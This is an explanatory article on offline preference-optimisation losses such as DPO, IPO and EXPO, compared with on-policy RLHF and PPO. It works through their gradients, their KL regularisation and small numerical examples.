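# Offline preference-optimisation losses and how they compare with on-policy RLHF

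## RLHF and why it samples from the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets out the standard recipe, which starts with a model that has already learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect comparisons between answers and train a second model on them to score answers. The language model then writes answers, the second model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the language model towards those that scored well.

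That last stage is slow because the model has to keep writing new answers as it changes. Since 2023 researchers have proposed *offline* losses, which avoid this delay by using only stored answers. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labelled comparisons, without a scoring model. Whether offline losses can replace RLHF depends on what the new answers contribute to training.

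### Preference pairs and the reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a *policy*. RLHF involves two policies. The policy being trained is π_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model from which training starts.

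Suppose a model writes two responses to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" and a person marks the one she prefers. The prompt, the two responses and the label form a *preference pair*. The label can also come from another language model or from upvotes on Reddit comments, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) lists datasets of both kinds.

To turn such labels into scores, most RLHF work assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

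P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't show how good an answer is in absolute terms. Because the model gives each answer a single score, it also can't represent circular preferences, where most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation.

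The reward model r_φ is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number. Training minimises, over the stored pairs, the average of

−log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. If the reward model puts the preferred egg answer ahead by 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if it puts it behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. The pairs stay the same however φ changes. A random handful of them therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the whole loss, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs nothing more.

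### The RLHF objective and its gradient

With the reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

J(θ) = E_{y∼π_θ}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ || π_ref),

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and here it equals the average of log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses from π_θ. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and a policy free to chase its score can drift into text that scores well and reads as nonsense. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started. (The letter varies: Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, write λ for it.)

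For a single prompt, the two terms combine into one sum over all possible responses:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · R_θ(y), with R_θ(y) = r(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The parameters appear in two places, in the probabilities π_θ and inside R_θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) · R_θ(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · ∇R_θ(y).

The second term vanishes. It equals −β Σ_y π_θ ∇log π_θ, which is −β Σ_y ∇π_θ, and probabilities that always sum to 1 have gradients that sum to 0. For the first term, the chain rule supplies what the literature calls the log-derivative identity, ∇π_θ = π_θ · ∇log π_θ. Substituting it leaves

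∇J = E_{y∼π_θ}[ R_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ].

To estimate the policy gradient, a program samples responses from the current model, π_θ, scores each one, and raises or lowers its log-probability in proportion to the score. The gradient is an average over π_θ, which changes with each update. The old responses then come from the wrong distribution, so the next gradient requires new ones. This is why Hu and colleagues describe the RLHF loss as "not directly amenable to SGD".

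Ignoring this can cause serious errors. Suppose there are only two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0.8, and the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing A. It currently chooses A 90% of the time. Without the KL penalty, the true gradient is 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.018, a small push towards A. With stored responses from a reference policy that chose each half the time, the same formula gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.31, a large push towards B, the worse response. Subtracting the policy's average reward from each score, a standard way to reduce noise, corrects the sign here, but the estimate is still more than four times the true gradient.

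Multiplying each stored response's contribution by its *importance weight*, π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), corrects the answer exactly in the example with two possible responses, bringing it back to 0.018. For real text, the weight is a product over tokens (the word fragments that a model emits one at a time). If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000. A few such responses dominate the average, and a response missing from the store contributes nothing, whatever its weight would have been.

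### PPO and the price of generation

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm on which many early RLHF projects built, uses importance weights over short distances only. It samples a batch of responses from a snapshot of the policy, π_old, and commonly takes one to four gradient steps on the batch before sampling again. For each token it computes the ratio ρ = π_θ / π_old and maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

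where A, the *advantage*, measures how much better the token turned out than expected. With ε = 0.2, a token with positive advantage stops receiving any push once it has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling time. The "expected" part comes from a value model, a further network that predicts the eventual reward at each token. A PPO run thus holds the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model, and it trains two of the four.

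Generating responses takes up much of each training step. In their survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the step when updates wait for generation to finish. In their own runs, generation took 49% of the step on a workload with fairly short responses and 58% on a version with long written-out reasoning. A model decodes its response token by token, and the slowest response in a batch holds up the rest. In the workloads that *RollPacker* (2025) describes, three quarters of responses ended within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest ran to 16,000.

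The share of each training step spent on generation depends heavily on response length. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with responses capped at 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at caps of 32,000 or more. *TAILROLL* (2026) cut generation on a mathematics workload from 1,946 seconds per step to 1,287, but generation still took just over half of the step. Most of these measurements come from reinforcement learning with long outputs, such as written-out reasoning. Chat answers are usually shorter, so generation probably takes a smaller share in preference tuning, but an offline loss requires no generation during training at all.

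### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order of its two arguments decides whose responses go into the average:

- Reverse KL: KL(π_θ || π_ref) = E_{y∼π_θ}[ log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]
- Forward KL: KL(π_ref || π_θ) = E_{y∼π_ref}[ log π_ref(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x) ]

RLHF uses reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's own responses, so the penalty would require fresh samples even without a reward term. Forward KL averages over responses from the reference policy, which never changes. One can therefore sample those responses once, store them and use them to estimate the gradient, −E_{y∼π_ref}[ ∇log π_θ(y|x) ], throughout training.

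The two also punish different faults. Suppose the reference policy answers the egg question with "seven minutes" half the time, with "it depends how you like it" 49% of the time, and with a joke 1% of the time. Here are two ways to depart from it, with divergences in natural-log units:

| New policy | Seven minutes | It depends | Joke | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly drops "it depends" | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
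| Jokes half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Reverse KL heavily penalises a policy for adopting responses that the reference would hardly ever give. Forward KL penalises such responses comparatively little, but heavily penalises the loss of responses that the reference gives often. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL makes a loss easier to train, but it also changes which policies are penalised.

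### Offline, off-policy, online, on-policy

*Offline* and *online* describe when the data are collected. An offline method trains on a dataset that was complete before training began, while an online method collects data as it trains. *On-policy* and *off-policy* describe which policy wrote the responses. Responses are on-policy if they come from the current version of the model in training, and off-policy otherwise. Writers on preference training often use *offline* interchangeably with *off-policy*, and *online* with *on-policy*, although the two distinctions are separate.

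Online and offline training can each be on-policy or off-policy. PPO's first gradient step on a new batch is online and on-policy. Many large training systems generate and update at the same time to keep their processors busy, so a batch may come from a model several updates old. Gholipour and colleagues call this *policy lag*, and it makes the training online but slightly off-policy. DPO on the preference data for Olmo 3, an open model, is offline and clearly off-policy. Lambert notes that the preferred responses came from one Qwen model and the rejected ones from a much smaller one. Offline training is on-policy only for its first update, and only if the stored responses came from π_ref and training starts at π_ref.

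Published papers use "on-policy" and "off-policy" more loosely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) classes PPO as on-policy and DPO as off-policy, while Ivison and colleagues draw the same line with "online" and "offline". In *WPO* (2024), "off-policy" refers to preference pairs sampled from other models. Lambert describes some of the Tülu 3 preference data as "on-policy" because some responses came from the model about to be fine-tuned, although they were not resampled as the model changed. A claim that "on-policy data helps" can therefore mean that continual resampling helps or only that a better-matched fixed dataset does, and the two require very different amounts of compute.

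### Data outside the preference pairs

Sampling from the policy also gives RLHF material that the labelled pairs do not contain. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, use the term *out-of-preference data* for material of this sort. It comes in three kinds:

- **New responses to known prompts.** Midway through training, the model writes a third answer about boiling eggs, which no judge has compared with the other two.
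- **New prompts.** A user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The question goes into the training set with no labelled answers attached.
- **Unlabelled reference responses.** Before training, the starting model writes fifty answers to the egg question, and the developers store them unranked.

*Policy Optimization in RLHF* deals with the first two kinds. Both need the reward model to supply the missing judgement, so their usefulness depends on how well the reward model generalises beyond the pairs it was fitted to. The third kind needs no judgement if it is used only to anchor the policy. For example, the loss in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) includes a term averaged over responses from a fixed policy, which can be π_ref.

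In an early comparison, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) tested DPO and PPO summarisation policies on news articles, a kind of text on which neither had trained. PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts that DPO never used. When GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with the dataset's reference summaries, DPO's won 36% of the time and PPO's 26%, with sampling randomness at its lowest setting. Extra prompts therefore do not guarantee an advantage, but the two methods differed in many other ways, so the result cannot isolate the effect of the extra prompts.

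DPO uses none of the three kinds. EXPO, the method of Hu and colleagues, uses the third. It adds a penalty averaged over stored reference responses to the preference term, and SGD can minimise the sum. How good a policy such losses can produce without sampling from the model being trained is partly a mathematical question. It is harder to say what these methods lose when that model begins to favour responses outside the stored data, and when unlabelled prompts or responses can compensate for that loss.

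## DPO and IPO: losses on labelled pairs alone

DPO doesn't need sampling because the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward function, a formula gives the policy that maximises J, and rearranging that formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Substituting this expression into a loss for fitting reward models gives a loss for training the language model directly.

### From the RLHF optimum to the DPO loss

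Take a single prompt and divide the objective by β, which leaves the best policy unchanged:

J(π)/β = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y)/β − log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ).

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r/β = log( π_r / π_ref ) + log Z(x), and substituting this into the objective leaves

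J(π)/β = −KL(π || π_r) + log Z(x).

The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions match, so π_r is the unique optimum.

In the earlier egg question, the reference probabilities are 0.5 for "seven minutes", 0.49 for "it depends" and 0.01 for the joke. If the first answer has a reward of 1 and the others 0, then with β = 1 the weights are 0.5e, 0.49 and 0.01, which sum to Z = 1.86. The optimal policy then produces "seven minutes" 73% of the time. Halving β raises that to 88%.

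For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. *Direct Preference Optimization* avoids the sum by solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. In the egg example with β = 1, the log-ratios are 0.38 for "seven minutes" and −0.62 for "it depends". Neither equals the true reward, but they differ by 1, as the true rewards do.

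It remains to put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π_r and fit it to the labels as one would fit a reward model. Write h for the difference of log-ratios on a pair:

h_θ = log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

The DPO loss is then the average of −log σ( β·h_θ ) over the labelled pairs. It is the reward-model loss with the *implicit reward*, β log( π_θ / π_ref ), as the score. This substitution loses no generality because, as a theorem in the DPO paper shows, any reward function matches some policy's implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt, which affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

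The gradient for one pair is

−β · σ( −β·h_θ ) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ].

A descent step therefore pushes the policy towards the preferred response and away from the other, most strongly when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Every response in the formula comes from the stored data, so SGD works as it does when training a reward model.

### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

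DPO and RLHF produce the same policy under three conditions. There must be enough labels to determine how often people prefer one response to another, the comparisons must cover every response the reference policy can produce, and the policy must be able to represent any probability distribution over responses.

Human preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF run on the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward, provided a best fit exists, so both methods share that reward's errors. Suppose 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Each preference has log-odds of about 1, so the model requires log-odds of about 2 for A over C, or 88%. If only 73% prefer A to C, no reward function fits all three percentages,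 even though they rank A, B and C consistently.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model by adding up the preference log-odds around each triangle of responses. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when the model holds. A larger network can reduce other errors in their bounds, but not the error from this mismatch.

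A stronger assumption is that the policy can represent any distribution. No real language model satisfies it, because a model has far fewer parameters than texts it could write. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can go wrong even with unlimited labels from a true Bradley–Terry reward. In their example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter, θ, assigns them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the responses with rewards 2 and 1.

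DPO fits those comparisons by raising θ, which also lowers the probability of the best response. With β = 10 and only that one comparison in the data, θ settles at 0.1. The best response's probability drops from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average reward from 2 to 1.97. RLHF with the true reward would lower θ and raise the average reward. A policy with freely adjustable probabilities would not have this problem, because it could fit every comparison at once, however often each one appeared. The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the loss to supply some of that freedom, and Gopalan and colleagues report that it consistently beats DPO on held-out preferences in language-model tests.

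Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim a further condition, that the methods are equivalent if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. That seems too strong. Suppose the reference makes the worse response ten times as likely as the better one, the reward gap is 1 and β is 1. The RLHF optimum still makes the worse response 3.7 times as likely. With ample labels, DPO's optimum has h = 1, which gives the same policy. The methods are therefore equivalent here, even though both leave the worse response more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also ends there, because that policy is its best trade-off between reward and KL. They add constraints that require the preferred response to be more likely, so their objective differs from RLHF's.

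### IPO and the general pairwise family

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, begins with a different reward. A response's score is the probability that it beats a random response from the distribution that generated the pairs. This score lies between 0 and 1, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward grows without limit as a preference approaches certainty. The same closed-form optimum applies, and IPO fits it by regression. With their τ written as β, the loss averages

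( h_θ − 1/(2β) )²

over the labelled pairs. If β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, so the preferred response should gain on its rival by a factor of e⁵, about 148, relative to the reference. If β = 1, the factor is 1.6.

DPO and IPO both apply a fixed function to h. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), point out that h acts as the score of a two-way classifier and the label as the right answer. Most convex losses from the classification literature therefore yield a preference loss. Three of them were already in use, the hinge loss in a method called SLiC:

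| Method | Loss, with u = β·h | Effect on a pair as u grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^−u) | The push weakens but never stops |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − u) | The push stops at u = 1 |
| IPO (squared) | (u − ½)² | The push reverses above u = ½ |

The f-DPO method instead replaces the logarithm in h with the derivative of a function f. Hu and colleagues describe it as starting from RLHF, with the KL penalty replaced by a different divergence, defined by f. They put all these losses in one class and prove limits on what any loss in that class can achieve.

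In DPO, IPO and the rest of the GPO family, the reference policy enters the loss only through one number per pair, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x), which can be computed once and stored. If the data compare only the first two of three responses, a reference that gives all three equal probability produces the same loss as one that gives them 1%, 1% and 98%. The reference also supplies the starting weights, but this is part of the training setup rather than the loss.

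Tang and colleagues compare the regularisation in these losses with RLHF's KL penalty. When the policy is close to the reference, a smooth loss of this family splits into a term that rewards a larger h and a penalty proportional to h², both averaged over the stored pairs. The gradient of reverse KL also has the form of the gradient of a squared log-ratio penalty, but it is averaged over fresh samples from π_θ.

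The difference appeared in experiments on a summarisation model. With strong regularisation, the stored-pair penalty rose from about 0.03 to 3 as the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 30. With weak regularisation, the policy moved further from the reference policy, and the stored-pair penalty predicted the KL divergence poorly.

### One label per pair

Preference datasets commonly have one label per pair. DPO's loss on such a pair, −log σ( β·h ), keeps falling as h grows and approaches zero only as h goes to infinity. Because the preferred response's probability cannot exceed 1, h can go to infinity only if the other response's probability goes to zero. This is true for every positive β and every reference that gives both responses some probability. If the labels contain no cycles and the policy is flexible enough, it happens on all the pairs at once, so β, which is meant to keep the policy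 near the reference, does not affect where the loss is lowest.

Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of 50%, the RLHF optimum under the true reward gives B a probability of 20%. If the dataset has only one label for the pair, whichever response it favours appears to win 100% of the time. Even with three independent labels, all three favour A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and DPO's minimiser then gives B zero probability.

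A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem, since the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF avoids it because developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so the KL penalty works against a finite gap. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

In one experiment, DPO and IPO were each trained for 18,000 steps on three responses, with one label for each pair and a clear winner. DPO put nearly all the probability on the winner at every regularisation strength tested, whereas IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when regularisation was strong.

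Language models trained with DPO rarely look so extreme, and the number of training steps is a large part of the reason. Consider just two responses, a uniform reference, one label, and plain gradient descent on the log-odds with a step size of 0.001. The table gives the probability of the preferred response:

| β | DPO, 20,000 steps | DPO, 200,000 steps | DPO's minimiser | IPO's minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
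| 1 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.51 |

With β = 10 the run looks well regularised, and it would need around 10²¹ steps to reach 99%. The gradient contains the factor σ(−β·h), which shrinks exponentially, so a large β slows training without changing where it converges. If a developer stops training at the point shown in either column, β will appear to be regularising the run.

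Tang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this account. They trained summarisation policies for 20,000 steps at many values of β, saved each one every 2,000 steps, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge the results. Performance rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model. At β = 0.01, DPO policies easily moved far enough to lose performance, while at β = 100 they barely moved. At values in between, one could reach a given KL by choosing β and then when to stop training. When β was chosen separately for each loss, the logistic, hinge and squared losses reached about the same peak quality.

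DPO can still be useful despite its degenerate minimiser, but its regularisation then comes from the whole training run, including the step size, its schedule and the number of passes over the data. Sharing parameters across prompts probably helps too, because it can prevent the model from fitting every label separately. None of these effects is reliable. The three-response test used Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam scales up small gradients, so the slow tail in the table gives less protection than it would under plain gradient descent.

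### Probability outside the pairs

IPO's finite target cures the runaway ratio. It still sets only a ratio, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out, and leaves each response's own probability free. Take three responses, a uniform reference, and data in which judges compared only the first two and preferred the first. With β = 1, two quite different policies come out as follows:

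| Policy | DPO loss | IPO loss | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.405 | 0.037 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) | 0.405 | 0.037 | 0.94 | 1.75 |

In both policies the first response is twice as likely as the second, so h = log 2 and their losses are equal. The same is true for any β and any other loss in the GPO family. Their KL penalties differ because they include the third response.

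Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, where the loss has infinitely many minimisers because one of three responses never appears in a comparison. They also prove that the minimiser is unique if the comparisons cover exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce. f-DPO replaces the logarithm, which changes which policies tie, but ties remain because there is still only one equation for two unknown probabilities.

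The implicit reward can be higher for an unlabelled response than for the preferred one. Under (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) with β = 1, the preferred response has an implicit reward of −0.51, while the third response, which was never labelled, has 0.74. A separate reward model would also have to estimate the third response's score without a label, but RLHF would then sample that response and apply a KL penalty if the policy overused it.

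With real text, almost every possible response is unlabelled, like the third one. A prompt usually has only two labelled responses out of an enormous number of possible ones, and how training changes the probabilities of the rest depends on how the network generalises.

### Why preferred responses become less likely

Researchers have repeatedly observed that DPO lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, with the rejected ones falling faster. Razin and colleagues named this *likelihood displacement*. Standard accuracy figures can miss it. Wills and colleagues analyse how often a policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model, and note that this ratio can improve even when both probabilities fall. Both policies in the last table have perfect accuracy by this measure.

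The undetermined total makes displacement possible but does not cause it. If each response had its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a DPO step on one pair would raise the preferred response's score and lower the other's, making the preferred response more likely. In a neural network, the two responses share parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of the dispreferred response can also lower that of the preferred one.

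Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out when that happens. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of log π_θ for the preferred and rejected responses. A loss on the pair moves the parameters along d_w·s_w − d_l·s_l, where d_w is the strength of the push on the preferred response and d_l the strength of the push against the rejected one. For very small steps, the log-probabilities change at the rates

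- preferred: d_w·‖s_w‖² − d_l·⟨s_w, s_l⟩
- rejected: d_w·⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − d_l·‖s_l‖²

In fine-tuning, the inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is typically positive, meaning that the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. DPO and IPO both have d_w = d_l, so the preferred response loses probability whenever ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ exceeds ‖s_w‖². Suppose s_w has length 1, s_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The inner product is then 1.6, and the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses change in proportion to −0.6 and −2.4. The margin widens by 1.8 in the same units, so the loss falls even though both responses become less likely.

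In this example, training can hold the preferred response steady and still push the other down only if d_w/d_l lies between 1.6 and 2.5. Chen and colleagues call this range the *disentanglement band*. Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the gradients of the two responses during training to bring the ratio into the band, without changing the reported loss. They found that it often produced the intended pattern across several losses and model sizes, with better benchmark results in several settings. The equations describe training on one pair with infinitely small steps. Chen and colleagues do not offer them as exact predictions of a run, in which thousands of pairs act on the same parameters.

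Some newer losses separate the two responses from the outset. For a method called DIL-BCE, the pushes that Chen and colleagues list correspond to the loss

log( 1 + π_ref(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_w|x) ) + log( 1 + π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ),

which depends on each response's own change from the reference as well as on their ratio. For the two policies that DPO and IPO could not tell apart, it gives 1.24 and 2.90, so it favours the one that keeps more probability on the preferred response. Losses of this kind more often suppressed the rejected response without dragging the preferred one down in Chen and colleagues' diagnostic runs.

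Displacement can come from DPO's solution itself, not only from the path that training takes. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives an example with a restricted policy class, in which DPO's solution puts every response in the preference data below its reference probability. The restriction lets DPO assign wrongly high rewards to responses outside the data, and the probability moves to those responses. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO also fails in this example. The paper's method, χPO, replaces the KL-based regularisation with one based on a chi-squared divergence, which in this example raises the preferred response above its reference probability.

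Reward calibration and DIL-BCE still use only the two labelled responses. If the preferred response's probability stays the same and the rejected one's falls, the freed probability must move to unlabelled responses, and neither loss has a term that distinguishes sensible ones from gibberish.

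## EXPO: why its two-part loss needs only stochastic gradient descent

EXPO (explicit preference optimisation) adds a term that DPO and IPO lack. The term rises when the policy lowers the probability of responses the reference model would give, whether or not anyone has labelled them.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) first introduced the loss in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* as TYPO, for "tame your preference optimization". A year later, Hu and colleagues presented it as the *compositional* EXPO loss, alongside a *regression* version that uses only labelled pairs.

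### The two terms

The compositional loss is

L(θ) = E_{(x, y_w, y_l)∼D}[ log( 1 + π_θ(y_l|x) / π_θ(y_w|x) ) ] + λ · E_{x, y∼π_ref}[ −log π_θ(y|x) ],

where D is the distribution of labelled pairs and λ sets the weight of the second term. Hu and colleagues call this form *separable*, because the labels enter only the first, supervised term and the reference policy enters only the second, the regulariser.

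The supervised term treats the policy as a judge. Suppose the policy has written one of two responses, y₁ or y₂. The chance that it wrote y₁ is

p_θ(y₁ over y₂) = π_θ(y₁|x) / ( π_θ(y₁|x) + π_θ(y₂|x) ).

EXPO defines the policy's preference for y_w over y_l as p_θ = π_θ(y_w|x)/(π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)) and measures its KL divergence from the human preference probability p*. The value of p* is unknown, but each human label is a sample from it. Apart from a constant, the divergence equals the average of −log p_θ over these labels, where y_w is the winner and −log p_θ = log(1 + π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)). If 80% of people prefer A to B, this term is lowest when the policy makes A four times as likely as B.

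The regulariser is forward KL without the average of log π_ref, which training cannot change. This leaves the supervised fine-tuning loss, applied to text generated by the reference model.

EXPO's regulariser distinguishes the policies (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97), which have the same loss under DPO and IPO. With λ = 0.1 and the average of log π_ref added back, EXPO's loss is 0.44 for the first and 0.58 for the second, so it favours the policy closer to the uniform reference.

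### Why the gradient passes inside both averages

Each term has the form Σ_z q(z) · ℓ_θ(z), where z is an item of data, q(z) the probability of drawing it and ℓ_θ(z) its loss. In the supervised term, z is a prompt with two responses and a label. In the regulariser, it is a prompt with one reference response, and q(z) is the probability of the prompt times π_ref(y|x). The parameters θ appear in ℓ_θ but not in q, so

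∇ Σ_z q(z) · ℓ_θ(z) = Σ_z q(z) · ∇ℓ_θ(z) = E_{z∼q}[ ∇ℓ_θ(z) ].

If responses have a maximum length, the sum has finitely many terms, so its gradient is the sum of the terms' gradients as long as each ℓ_θ is differentiable.

If we draw B items from q and average their gradients, the average has the expectation on the right-hand side, because each gradient does. Doing this separately for the two terms gives g_sup and g_reg, and g_sup + λ·g_reg is an unbiased estimate of ∇L. SGD needs only this estimate, although for a neural network even an exact gradient would not guarantee reaching the global minimum.

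The gradients for single items are

- labelled pair: −w · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ], with w = π_θ(y_l|x) / ( π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x) )
- reference response: −∇log π_θ(y|x)

The weight w is the probability that the policy, used as a judge, would pick the wrong response. We can compute everything here by running the current policy on stored text.

The argument fails for reverse KL because the average is weighted by π_θ itself. Differentiating only the log-ratios gives zero on average, as in the RLHF gradient, because probabilities sum to 1. If a program sampled responses from the policy and differentiated their average log-ratio as if they were ordinary data, its updates would therefore be pure noise, even with fresh samples at every step. The true gradient comes from the shift in the sampling distribution, which the policy-gradient formula captures.

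### The training loop

A complete run of the compositional loss looks like this:

1. Before training, sample one or more responses from π_ref for every prompt, and store them.
2. At each step, draw a batch of labelled pairs and compute g_sup.
3. Draw a batch of stored reference responses and compute g_reg.
4. Update θ to θ − η·(g_sup + λ·g_reg), where η is the step size, and return to step 2.

EXPO therefore needs no samples from the policy being trained, but it still needs responses from the reference model. Unlike PPO, it can generate all of them in bulk with a frozen model, so no update has to wait for the slowest response. Later runs with a different λ or step size can reuse the same responses, whereas each PPO run has to generate its own. A single EXPO run does not necessarily need fewer responses than a PPO run. TYPO used one stored response per prompt, and a PPO run that passes once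 over the same prompts with one response each would generate just as many.

The regulariser adds some compute to each step because EXPO's policy processes three responses per labelled pair, while DPO's processes two. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass and all responses are equally long, EXPO uses the equivalent of 9 single-response forward passes per pair. DPO uses 8 if the reference model scores both responses during training, or 6 if those scores are already stored. EXPO never needs the reference model in memory during training, because log π_ref drops out of the gradient.

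The regulariser can also use unlabelled prompts, since it needs only a reference response to each. Hu and colleagues offer this in reply to the criticism that DPO ignores such prompts. On these prompts, however, the regulariser can only keep the policy close to the reference.

The stored responses may not follow π_ref exactly. For TYPO's regulariser, Hu and colleagues sampled with top-p set to 0.8, which at each position keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 80% probability. If the reference policy gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, this setting keeps the first two and raises their probabilities to 0.71 and 0.29. The researchers also limited the choice to 60 tokens and penalised repetition. The gradients are still unbiased, but they are gradients of a regulariser that pulls towards a narrower version of the reference policy.

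### Noise in the regulariser

Training starts with π_θ = π_ref, where the forward KL is at its minimum of zero. Its expected gradient there, −E_{y∼π_ref}[ ∇log π_θ(y|x) ], is therefore also zero, but the gradient on any one stored response generally is not.

In the egg question, the reference answers "seven minutes" half the time. If each response has its own adjustable score, a stored "seven minutes" pushes that answer's score up by 0.5, and either of the other responses pushes it down by 0.5. Half the stored responses are "seven minutes", so the pushes cancel on average. But a batch of eight might contain six responses that push one way and two that push the other, which changes the policy even though it needs no correction.

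The cancellation also depends on having enough different responses. If the dataset holds one response per prompt and training passes over it many times, the regulariser is lowest when the policy gives that response a probability of 1. SGD then still gives unbiased gradients, but of the loss on the stored sample rather than of the forward KL. On a single pass, each response is new to the policy, like a fresh draw. Hu and colleagues avoided the problem in their test on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue by training for one epoch.

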